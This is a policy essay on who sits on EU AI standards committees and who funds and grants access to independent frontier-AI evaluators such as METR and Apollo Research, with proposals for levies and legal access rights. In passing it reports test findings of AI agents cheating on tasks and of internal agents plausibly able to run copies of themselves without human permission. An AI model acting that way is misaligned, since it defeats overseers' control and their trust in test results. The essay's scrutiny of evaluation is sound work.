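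Europe doesn't have to accept what the international committees write. Some companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, to meet the Act's rules on quality management. That standard focused mainly on risks to the organisation using it, and one expert feared it would let companies weigh people's rights against lost profit. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for this purpose, and JTC 21 wrote its own standard. This was a good result for the public, although the Commission's veto probably contributed more to it than the number of consumer advocates taking part.

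### Who takes part in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whom others described as members.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
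| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, so these three companies had almost as many people as all of civil society.

The Commission said there were more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the count missed 57 of them, so civil society's share could be anywhere from 6.5% to 35%, and the share of corporations and consultancies from 39% to 68%. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who was missing. I am less sure, because a consultant looking for clients has a stronger reason to advertise membership on LinkedIn than a trade union official does.

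The Commission later cited a survey of JTC 21 that seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's count. In the survey, which began in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the two sources could be consistent if the survey counted consultants as independents, because 62% of the people in the earlier count are from outside corporations if consultancies aren't classed as business. The survey results are on a private online platform, so outsiders can't check how it classified people or how many replied. "More than half" also includes government officials, so we can't tell from it how many public-interest experts there were.

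The Commission defended industry's large role by saying that technical standards need industry's knowledge and that companies are their main users. It also said that civil society was much better represented than in other work on product safety. Both points are reasonable, but experts who don't work for companies that sell AI can also know a great deal about it.

Membership numbers also overstate how many people do the work. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people really followed the subject and at most five wrote the standards. A few persistent advocates could have a lot of influence in a group that small, and some told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference. But getting started is slow, and one expert from a non-profit waited nine months just for access to the documents.

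### Help for newcomers

The task group on inclusiveness began in January 2023 as a joint initiative of ETUC and SBS. An ETUC representative has led it from the start, and someone from ANEC later became co-chair. The group meets monthly and publishes a free newsletter. It also carried out the survey of participants and has proposed changes to how JTC 21 works.

Even ANEC, the best funded of the three public-interest organisations, has needed foundation money for its AI work. The Mercator Foundation paid for a project with the European consumer federation BEUC from 2022 to 2024. ANEC then used money from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries. The experts met in Brussels in April 2025 for training and talks with Commission officials, and were due to follow the work of JTC 21 and their national committees for the rest of the year.

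Nine people is a large addition to the 13 from civil society in the only public count. But ANEC planned the task force for 2025, and the first standard the Commission had requested didn't go out for public comment until that autumn. A one-year project could train people for this long process but not pay them until it ends. ANEC also used foundation money to produce a checklist on fundamental rights, which civil-society groups can apply to each draft during the public comment period. The checklist will still be useful after the grant ends if somebody has time to use it.

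About 200 people registered for JTC 21's full meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ANEC, ETUC and SBS attended, as did the equality network Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights and the non-profit ForHumanity. People from SaferAI came as members of national delegations. ECOS is not on the newsletter's list, which fits the Commission's description of it as less active. The newsletter doesn't give how many people came from each organisation, so we can't calculate civil society's share of the meeting.

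### The dispute over secrecy

Researchers can use Codex's participant lists to follow individual experts from year to year, but the rules of CEN and CENELEC prevent anyone from doing this with their experts. Under their code of conduct, experts are not to reveal other participants' names or employers without consent. Even the Commission says it can see only which national body appointed each person.

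Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to disclose experts' employers, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes. The Commission replied that its usual rules for expert groups, which bar people with conflicts of interest, would exclude the companies whose knowledge the committee needed. It also argued that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money by selling standards.

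Neither argument justifies hiding who employs the experts. A rule can require people to disclose an interest without excluding them for having one, as the reviewers of ICANN's GNSO recommended in 2015. In November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions, which are much weaker than an order to publish the list.

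### Six late drafts

JTC 21 originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. It missed that date, and the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to take effect. In October 2025 the boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC's technical work decided to speed up the standards. CEN and CENELEC announced that a small group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".

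The boards also shortened the last stage. If the national bodies respond positively during the public comment period, CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard without a formal vote. They will deal with any comments in the next version.

There was a good case for hurrying. Without standards, companies would have to work out for themselves what the law required, which is harder for a small firm than for Microsoft. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until the standards and other support were ready. Under that proposal, delays at JTC 21 could also have left the public without the Act's protections for longer.

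The committee's openness may have contributed to the delay. In September 2025 JTC 21's secretariat told EU governments that many of its experts were new to writing standards, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the argument over the 42001 standard had also delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some of the people it interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays.

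Some working-group experts raised concerns about the October decision. The November issue of the ETUC newsletter reports that JTC 21's chair drew up a plan to take account of them, but it doesn't describe the concerns or the plan. A consumer advocate might object because the decision moved much of the drafting out of the working groups, the only place where ANEC and ETUC have equal rights. The decision also weakened the public comment period, since a sound objection might not change anything until the second version. Skipping the formal vote matters less to the two organisations, because they never had a vote.

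CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the four funded organisations beforehand, and called the measures exceptional and temporary. The Commission promised to check each draft before the public saw it. How well the public was represented depends largely on who joined the drafting group, and the announcement didn't name its members. Choosing people who are already active favours those who could afford to stay involved. An ANEC expert who had worked on a draft for three years would have a strong claim to a place, while someone who joined through a one-year grant might not.

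The early results were mixed. The working group on quality management had agreed its draft unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting, so the new measures didn't produce that agreement. By December, two standards on trustworthy AI were moving noticeably faster and had dates for public comment in early 2026. But the drafts on datasets and bias were falling behind schedule, and the Commission had sent the cybersecurity draft back for extensive rewriting. In February 2026 the Commission was still worried about delays and had not yet approved any standard for the AI Act. The boards' target was the last quarter of 2026, so these early dates don't show whether the shortcut worked. A fair test would also compare the six published texts with the comments people sent in, to see what the public lost through the faster process.

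### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is more relevant to frontier AI. It covers topics including which models pose "systemic risk", what developers disclose about their training data and how they report serious incidents. The Commission has endorsed the Code, but it is voluntary, and following it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed the chairs, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and several academics. People from outside the AI companies therefore held some of the most influential positions, which is unusual among the bodies described here.

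Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. These totals are far larger than JTC 21's membership, but making one submission is much easier than following a standard for years. The totals also don't separate companies from public-interest groups.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained mainly about unequal access. Companies that build general-purpose models had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants could not attend. In January 2025, before the Code was finished, the group predicted that these companies would do most of the work on the Code's content. One expert from a non-profit called the process "company-driven" and pointed out that nobody would have to follow the Code.

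Such workshops make practical sense because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. But if a company told the chairs in a private workshop that a safety test was too expensive or technically impossible, no independent expert would be there to question the claim. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another chair, defended the first draft as a "unique opportunity for the EU". They said developers, most of them based outside Europe, would have to meet some basic rules and reduce risks they were uniquely placed to address.

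The Code also moved much faster than the standards. Its first draft appeared in November 2024, about three months after the AI Act became law, while JTC 21 took more than four years to release its first requested standard for public comment. A short process makes it less important to keep the same people involved, at least until somebody has to revise the Code or check whether companies are following it.

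## Who examines frontier AI independently, and who pays them?

Government institutes, non-profits and a few small companies do most of the outside examination of frontier AI. Taxpayers and donors, not the companies that build the models, pay most of the salaries of the best-known examiners. But the examiners' access usually depends on those companies, as does part of what they can publish. In November 2026, for example, the non-profit evaluator METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

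Funding for examiners of frontier AI has grown quickly, but much of the evidence is still inside the companies. ICANN and the IETF have nearly the opposite problem. Anyone can read their drafts, but somebody has to pay an expert to keep reading them.

### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its budget is well over twenty times what the EU pays its three public-interest organisations for all their work on standards. Developers let the institute test leading models before release. Its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people move from the companies to the public sector.

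A government that funds an examiner still has its own priorities. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. An official examiner may also tell ministers more than it tells the public. The institute published its first public overview of trends in December 2025, drawing on two years of testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

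In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work within the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test models before release. The EU's AI Office has stronger formal powers, because the AI Act lets it demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. A scientific panel of independent experts can also warn the office about dangerous models. The office still needs people who know how to examine these models, and it pays METR for some of that help.

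### METR and its donors

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began inside another non-profit and became independent in December 2023. It lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. Its donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its contract with the EU's AI Office supplies a small part of its income.

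In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about fifteen times what the Ford and MacArthur foundations awarded for public-interest work on internet standards over more than a decade. It is also far more than the $15 million METR sought in late 2025 for three lines of research in 2026, at about $5 million each (*Progress Report*, 2025). The $71 million may have to last several years, but lack of money is unlikely to stop METR from examining a model in 2027.

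METR takes no money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Barnes, METR's founder, described an earlier, less strict rule that allowed gifts from company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR accepts a lot of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when somebody runs a model. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The British institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An evaluator that lost its free tokens would have to raise more money or run weaker tests.

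### Evaluators that are companies

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people using them, used to operate under a non-profit sponsor. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public mission against profit. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its work was growing faster than a non-profit could easily serve. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropy still pays for its governance work and some of its research.

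This gives Apollo an income that doesn't depend on donors' changing interests. But Apollo plans to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which may include developers whose models it evaluates. It could then lose a customer over a critical evaluation.

Apollo tried to protect itself by reserving the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time of the change, so if it decides by simple majority, the other two directors can outvote him. If the board grows to six seats, mission directors would still hold only a third of them.

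Gray Swan, a startup, also tests models and sells security services. In December 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compared how often AI agents cheated on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A commercial tester can evidently publish results that embarrass a large developer, at least when the models are already on sale.

Large consultancies are entering the field too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, alongside METR. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it may well pass that test, but it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to businesses. The partnership gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if it doesn't depend on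 Anthropic financially.

### Researchers without special access

University groups and unpaid testers mostly use public models. They don't need the developer to approve their conclusions, but the developer can close their accounts if they break its terms of use. They can't see how the developer trained a model or what happened when its own staff used the model.

Independent evaluators can still find out a good deal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the public models in METR's latest tests were still improving exponentially at some tasks whose results a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains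 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So evaluators can't yet solve their staffing problems by having AI design their tests.

Money from developers can cause problems even for organisations that work largely from public information, such as Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the progress of AI. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models. In January 2025, Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of the o3 model. Mathematicians who wrote problems for the test, and readers who saw o3's impressive score, should have been able to find out who was paying.

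### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI systems that help build better AI systems could speed up progress so much that no one could supervise it. Outsiders could not have measured the speedup at Anthropic properly with access only to public models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by a small news site, reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. The summary also reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

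Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 weeks of work, compared with 21 weeks a year for the part-time IETF specialist budgeted earlier. METR's staff surely cost more per week, but the arrangement took a modest amount of expert time. Anthropic's permission was far more important to it than another large grant.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Several calculations were behind this judgment:

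- On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would be alarming. METR therefore based its overall figure partly on other evidence, much of which is missing from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

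Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, and someone worried about the speed of AI progress might agree with it, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Readers can't see the redacted text, so they can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary.

METR published a table of the subjects it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material included estimates of improvements in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported METR's view that no bottleneck it had observed would stop progress from accelerating further. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Readers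 would want to see the evidence on bottlenecks to judge whether that extrapolation is reasonable.

METR also couldn't finish checking how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Without such a check, it is hard for an outsider to test a developer's claims about how much it spends on safety.

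METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Is this worse than usual?

Redactions mattered less in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR left out some details about an assurance checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato, who works at METR, said none of these redactions affected its conclusions.

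METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and told it how they used those models. According to METR's announcement, reposted as Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running copies of themselves without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

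| METR's work | Access | What the developer could withhold | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI's model and some of its reasoning | Some details and extracts | None on the conclusions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Internal models and information from four companies | Non-public evidence | Companies had no editorial control |
| Study of Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks with staff and internal data | Any non-public information | Most of the key evidence missing |

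The trend may simply reflect the questions being studied, since a study of how a company makes progress involves more trade secrets than a test of whether a finished model can do something dangerous. If so, greater access will often mean more redactions, and the most interesting studies will be the hardest to check.

Developers have not prevented METR from criticising them. In May 2026 METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample and vague questions in a staff survey. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next version, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

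These examples come from companies that agreed to let METR examine them. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* don't include xAI or any Chinese developer. A company with more to hide can refuse to take part, and then there will be no report on it, not even a redacted one.

METR's duties to developers also restrict discussion among its own staff. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means fewer colleagues can notice a mistake.

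Ajeya Cotra, another member of METR's staff, thinks the secrecy is a problem for the whole field. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that people talk too readily about "auditing" AI companies. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies' good scores on safety tests may show only that they trained their models to pass. Until there are settled methods, a private audit amounts to asking the public to trust somebody's judgment, and other researchers can't do much to improve the methods if they never see the evidence.

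### Should developers pay for testing?

Apollo Research thinks developers should pay the evaluators who test their models. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) advocates fair compensation for evaluators and says the field should model itself on larger, established industries. One argument for this is that developers create the risks and earn the profits, so it seems odd for charitable foundations to pay for checking developers' products. Regular fees would also let testers hire people for longer than a grant lasts.

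Working closely with developers also gives testers access nobody else has. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing a model just before release is too late for some problems. It cited an incident that year involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said the cause arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants "embedded" evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic has since described METR's access as employee-like.

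The usual objection is that a tester who needs repeat business will avoid upsetting the client. The tester can do this without lying, by choosing milder wording, accepting a redaction without complaint or leaving an awkward question for next time. Readers would find it hard to tell any of these from ordinary professional caution.

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. METR took no fee from Anthropic but worried that it might lose access if it criticized the company. If only four or five companies build the most capable models, an evaluator that loses access to one company's models loses a large part of what it exists to study. Foundation money protects METR's staff salaries after a harsh report, but it can't restore access.

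Payment and access can also be hard to separate. An embedded evaluator needs the developer to provide computing power, secure equipment and many hours of employees' help, even if no money changes hands. Publishing the value of free tokens and staff time would at least let outsiders see how much an evaluator depends on each company.

### What industry can offer

Evaluators recruit from the same small group of people as the companies they examine, and those companies can offer recruits shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It raised about $81 billion, more than a thousand times METR's $71 million.

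An Anthropic researcher with 10,000 shares, an invented number, would have held $830,000 in stock at the offer price. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the share price about 45% higher by 4 December, which would make the stock worth roughly $1.2 million. The gain of about $370,000 is nearly three times the $135,000 salary assumed earlier for an expert on domain names. Share prices can fall just as quickly, and an employee may have to wait before selling, but a non-profit can't offer anything comparable.

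Barnes has written about how hard it is to compete with the companies for staff as they raise pay. The theory set out earlier predicts that many evaluators will eventually accept a job offer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's best-known paper, notes that one contributor who did the work at METR had since moved to Anthropic and another to a chip company.

However, at least seven of the paper's authors were still working at METR about twenty months later: Barnes, Thomas Broadley, Brian Goodrich, Nikola Jurkovic, Chris Painter, David Rein and Lucas Sato. They stayed while their skills became much more valuable. The large donations METR received may have helped by letting it pay well, and some of its staff presumably care a great deal about independence. Tracking everyone who wrote METR's papers for five years would give a proper retention rate, which none of the evaluators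 seems to publish.

It is also useful for people to move from AI companies to evaluators. Someone who has worked at OpenAI knows which questions to ask it. But former employees may still hold shares or hope to return, so evaluators need to ask about both.

The difference in computing costs is also large. An academic group can test a public model for a modest sum, but a serious evaluation may involve running AI agents for days, repeatedly. In July 2026 Epoch received a $600,000 grant just for computing, enough to pay the salaries of four of those experts for a year.

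### Leaving or staying

Some safety researchers at AI companies have decided they can do more good elsewhere. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

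On 8 October Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded staff in general to leave. One advantage of leaving is the freedom to speak, since an employee who publicly criticises a decision risks losing their job and perhaps a lot of money in shares. Respected safety researchers who stay can also reassure the public more than their influence justifies.

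The case for staying is that companies make decisions about training and release internally, often before any outsider knows about them. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models to be low-risk. Someone who holds that view might reasonably want to stay where those decisions are made. Outside examiners also depend on such people. If the most worried employees had all left before August, METR would have had to conduct its fifteen interviews with less worried colleagues.

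Bengio's advice would help independent scrutiny only if the people who left could find work examining AI. METR has a few dozen staff, so it could not quickly hire hundreds of researchers, and confidentiality agreements usually still bind former employees. A company's safety team certainly loses knowledge when someone leaves, but the gain outside depends on who hires that person and what they can see there.

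### Training programmes and their funders

Several fellowships prepare people for this work. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for a few months. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in US government offices, where they can advise on AI policy. Both pay participants for their time, while an ICANN fellowship mainly covers travel.

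Success is harder to define. If a programme counts every graduate who works on AI safety, a job on Anthropic's safety team counts the same as one at METR, even though the two affect the supply of independent examiners very differently. A useful survey would ask graduates who pays them, whether they own shares in a developer, and whether they can publish without a developer's permission, then repeat the questions after three and five years.

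People can also enter the field without a fellowship. METR reported in June 2026 that it had hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and given full-time jobs to some of its contractors. An evaluator with enough money can recruit technical people directly and teach them whatever else the job requires.

A few donors pay for much of the field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded MATS, Horizon and Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026 totaling about $26 million, including one for $22.7 million in October. Epoch has other supporters, but it would be in serious difficulty if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, as MacArthur seems to have done with internet standards.

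METR's list of donors is more varied, and Coefficient Giving isn't among those it names. But some of the money in AI safety comes from people who invested in the companies being examined. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested, according to the company's announcement. Moskovitz is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. METR's listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose principal funder is Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded.

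These donors may not want Anthropic to be treated gently. Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, and METR's reviews have been critical. But METR's stated rule on donations covers employees and not investors, although an early investor may have more money at stake than most employees. Publishing donors' holdings in AI companies would make conflicts of interest easier to judge.

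Anthropic's share sale will make the question of who pays more pressing. Many current and former employees now have much more to give away, and some will want to support AI safety. METR has to turn down gifts from current employees of frontier developers, but a smaller group with six months of funding left may find it much harder to refuse them.

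## Which of these arrangements could work for frontier AI?

ICANN, Codex and the IETF work mainly from published drafts, in meetings that outsiders can attend. A volunteer can look for flaws in an internet protocol without permission, but has to persuade other engineers that a flaw matters. Frontier models are private, and before release an evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to examine them.

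Developers also have better reasons for secrecy. Publishing a draft rule on domain names does little harm, but publishing a detailed report on how a model could help someone build a biological weapon might do a lot. Even a generous access law would probably admit fairly few people, after security checks.

AI also changes faster than the rules these bodies write. ICANN took about six years to reach a final report on its latest round of domain endings. A fellow who spent two years examining AI could see several generations of models, and the tests she designed in her first month might be far too easy by the end. The companies she examined would also be trying to hire her during that time.

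But the incentives are much the same. A few developers each stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on whether they can release a model. The risks fall on nearly everyone else, and no single person would gain enough from a careful evaluation to pay for one.

### An industry levy

*Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan makes its energy utilities fund grants to consumer advocates. Large utilities together contribute $2 million a year, split according to their sales to households, and small ones add $100,000. The governor appoints a five-member board to award the grants. Board members can't have recent jobs or financial ties with a utility, or belong to a group that is seeking a grant. In 2024 the board gave about $2.1 million to five organisations, which took part in 15 cases before the state's utility regulator.

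A similar board could pay people to examine frontier models. A developer that disliked a report couldn't cut the evaluator's pay, and evaluators could plan further ahead than a single grant allows. ICANN's fee-funded travel places survived a pandemic and complaints from the firms that pay for them, which suggests that funding from fees can be fairly stable. Michigan also fixes the total and then divides it among the companies, so one company's bad year doesn't shrink the fund.

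A levy wouldn't get anyone into a developer's offices, though, and developers would have good reason to lobby against it. A levy on revenue would also miss a company that spends billions on a dangerous model before it sells anything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, has a similar gap. Its strictest rules cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A June draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Basing the levy on AI spending instead of revenue would avoid this gap.

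### What 100 senior evaluators would cost

The two salaries in the budget below are invented. The budget also adds 30% for benefits, payroll taxes and office costs, and $300,000 per person for computing and secure equipment. Both of these figures are guesses.

| | Lower salary | Higher salary |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Benefits, taxes and office costs | $75,000 | $225,000 |
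| Computing and security | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost per evaluator | $625,000 | $1,275,000 |
| Cost of 100 evaluators | $62.5 million | $127.5 million |
| Levy on $80 billion of revenue | 0.08% | 0.16% |

The $80 billion is a rough estimate of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's at $10 billion. Both companies were smaller at the start of the year, so the estimate is about three times their combined third-quarter revenue, instead of four times. If the figure were $40 billion, the rates would double to 0.16% and 0.32%. Including Google, Meta and other developers would lower the rates.

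If the companies passed the whole levy on to customers, somebody with a $20-a-month chatbot subscription would pay an extra 19 to 38 cents a year. The companies already bill these customers, so a levy avoids the cost of collecting such small sums separately.

For comparison, the June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year for three years, according to Roll Call. That falls between the two totals in the table. The draft would also have allowed CAISI to pay technical experts more than usual.

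The higher salary costs $65 million a year more. Suppose it raised yearly retention from 80% to 90%, so that 10 people left each year instead of 20. The fund would pay $6.5 million for each departure it prevented. That is poor value unless the lower salary fails to attract good people, which it might, given what the companies can offer.

### Fellowships that lead to long posts

ICANN's 2017 survey suggests that short fellowships are better at finding people than at keeping them in policy work. An AI fellowship could improve on this by guaranteeing its best fellows a four- or five-year post at a university or a non-profit evaluator. The closest precedent is the Ford Foundation's five-year grant to ARTICLE 19, which supported specialists at the IETF and similar bodies.

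The guarantee should belong to the person rather than a project. A five-year plan to study one type of model could be obsolete within a year, but someone who knows how to design good tests can move on to the next type.

A secure post would help most with newcomers who would otherwise join a company because it was the only employer offering more than a year's work. It would do much less to keep experienced evaluators, because companies can offer them shares as well as a salary. A contract could require evaluators to wait a year before joining a developer they had examined. This would limit the conflict of interest but might put off good applicants.

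### A pooled donor fund

Donors can act sooner than a legislature, as METR showed by raising around $71 million in commitments in six months. If several foundations paid into one fund and a separate panel chose the evaluators, no donor could easily punish a particular group for its findings. This arrangement would be especially useful in AI safety, where some major donors have also invested in Anthropic.

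The Codex Trust Fund had many of these advantages but still closed when its funding from donors ran short. An AI fund would also have no power to make developers give experts access. Its best use may be to pay for work that must start before a levy can fund it, or for work on subjects that no regulator has asked about.

Asking the public directly for donations is unlikely to work. In the early 1980s, California's utility regulator considered letting consumer groups include fundraising appeals with customers' bills, a cheap way to reach millions of people. Westbrook and colleagues report that the US Supreme Court found such inserts could infringe the utilities' right to free speech. A law requiring AI companies to show users their critics' fundraising appeals could face the same objection.

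### Reserved seats

ICANN's noncommercial users have six votes on a council that makes policy. AI companies decide internally whether to release a model, and they have no equivalent council for outsiders to join. Seats for public-interest experts would make more sense on public bodies, such as the board that distributes the money from a levy. The July FRONTIER text also provides for expert panels to advise on which private verifiers should get or lose a licence. Reserving places on those panels for people without ties to developers would give them a say in who examines the models.

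Noncommercial users' votes at ICANN mattered most when those users had allies, and the same would probably be true for public-interest experts on an AI panel. One outsider on a panel of nine could ask awkward questions but would rarely change the result. Panel members would also need to see the unredacted evidence, or they would be voting on the developer's summary.

### A legal right of access

METR's study of Anthropic shows that access matters as much as money. The company removed most of the key evidence, and a levy would not have stopped it.

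The July FRONTIER text would require a very large developer to hire a licensed verifier and give it timely access to the records, staff and systems the verifier reasonably needed. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier's report would have to describe any serious limits on its access. The report would go to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the regulator saw it.

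The public version could still be redacted for reasons including trade secrets and national security. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the regulator to review a redaction they considered too broad, and the regulator would have 30 days to decide. The text doesn't give journalists or other researchers the same right.

A developer that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so the maximum fine would be roughly half a percent of its daily revenue. A company with something serious to hide might choose to pay. The bill also lets the US attorney general seek a court order, which would be a stronger threat.

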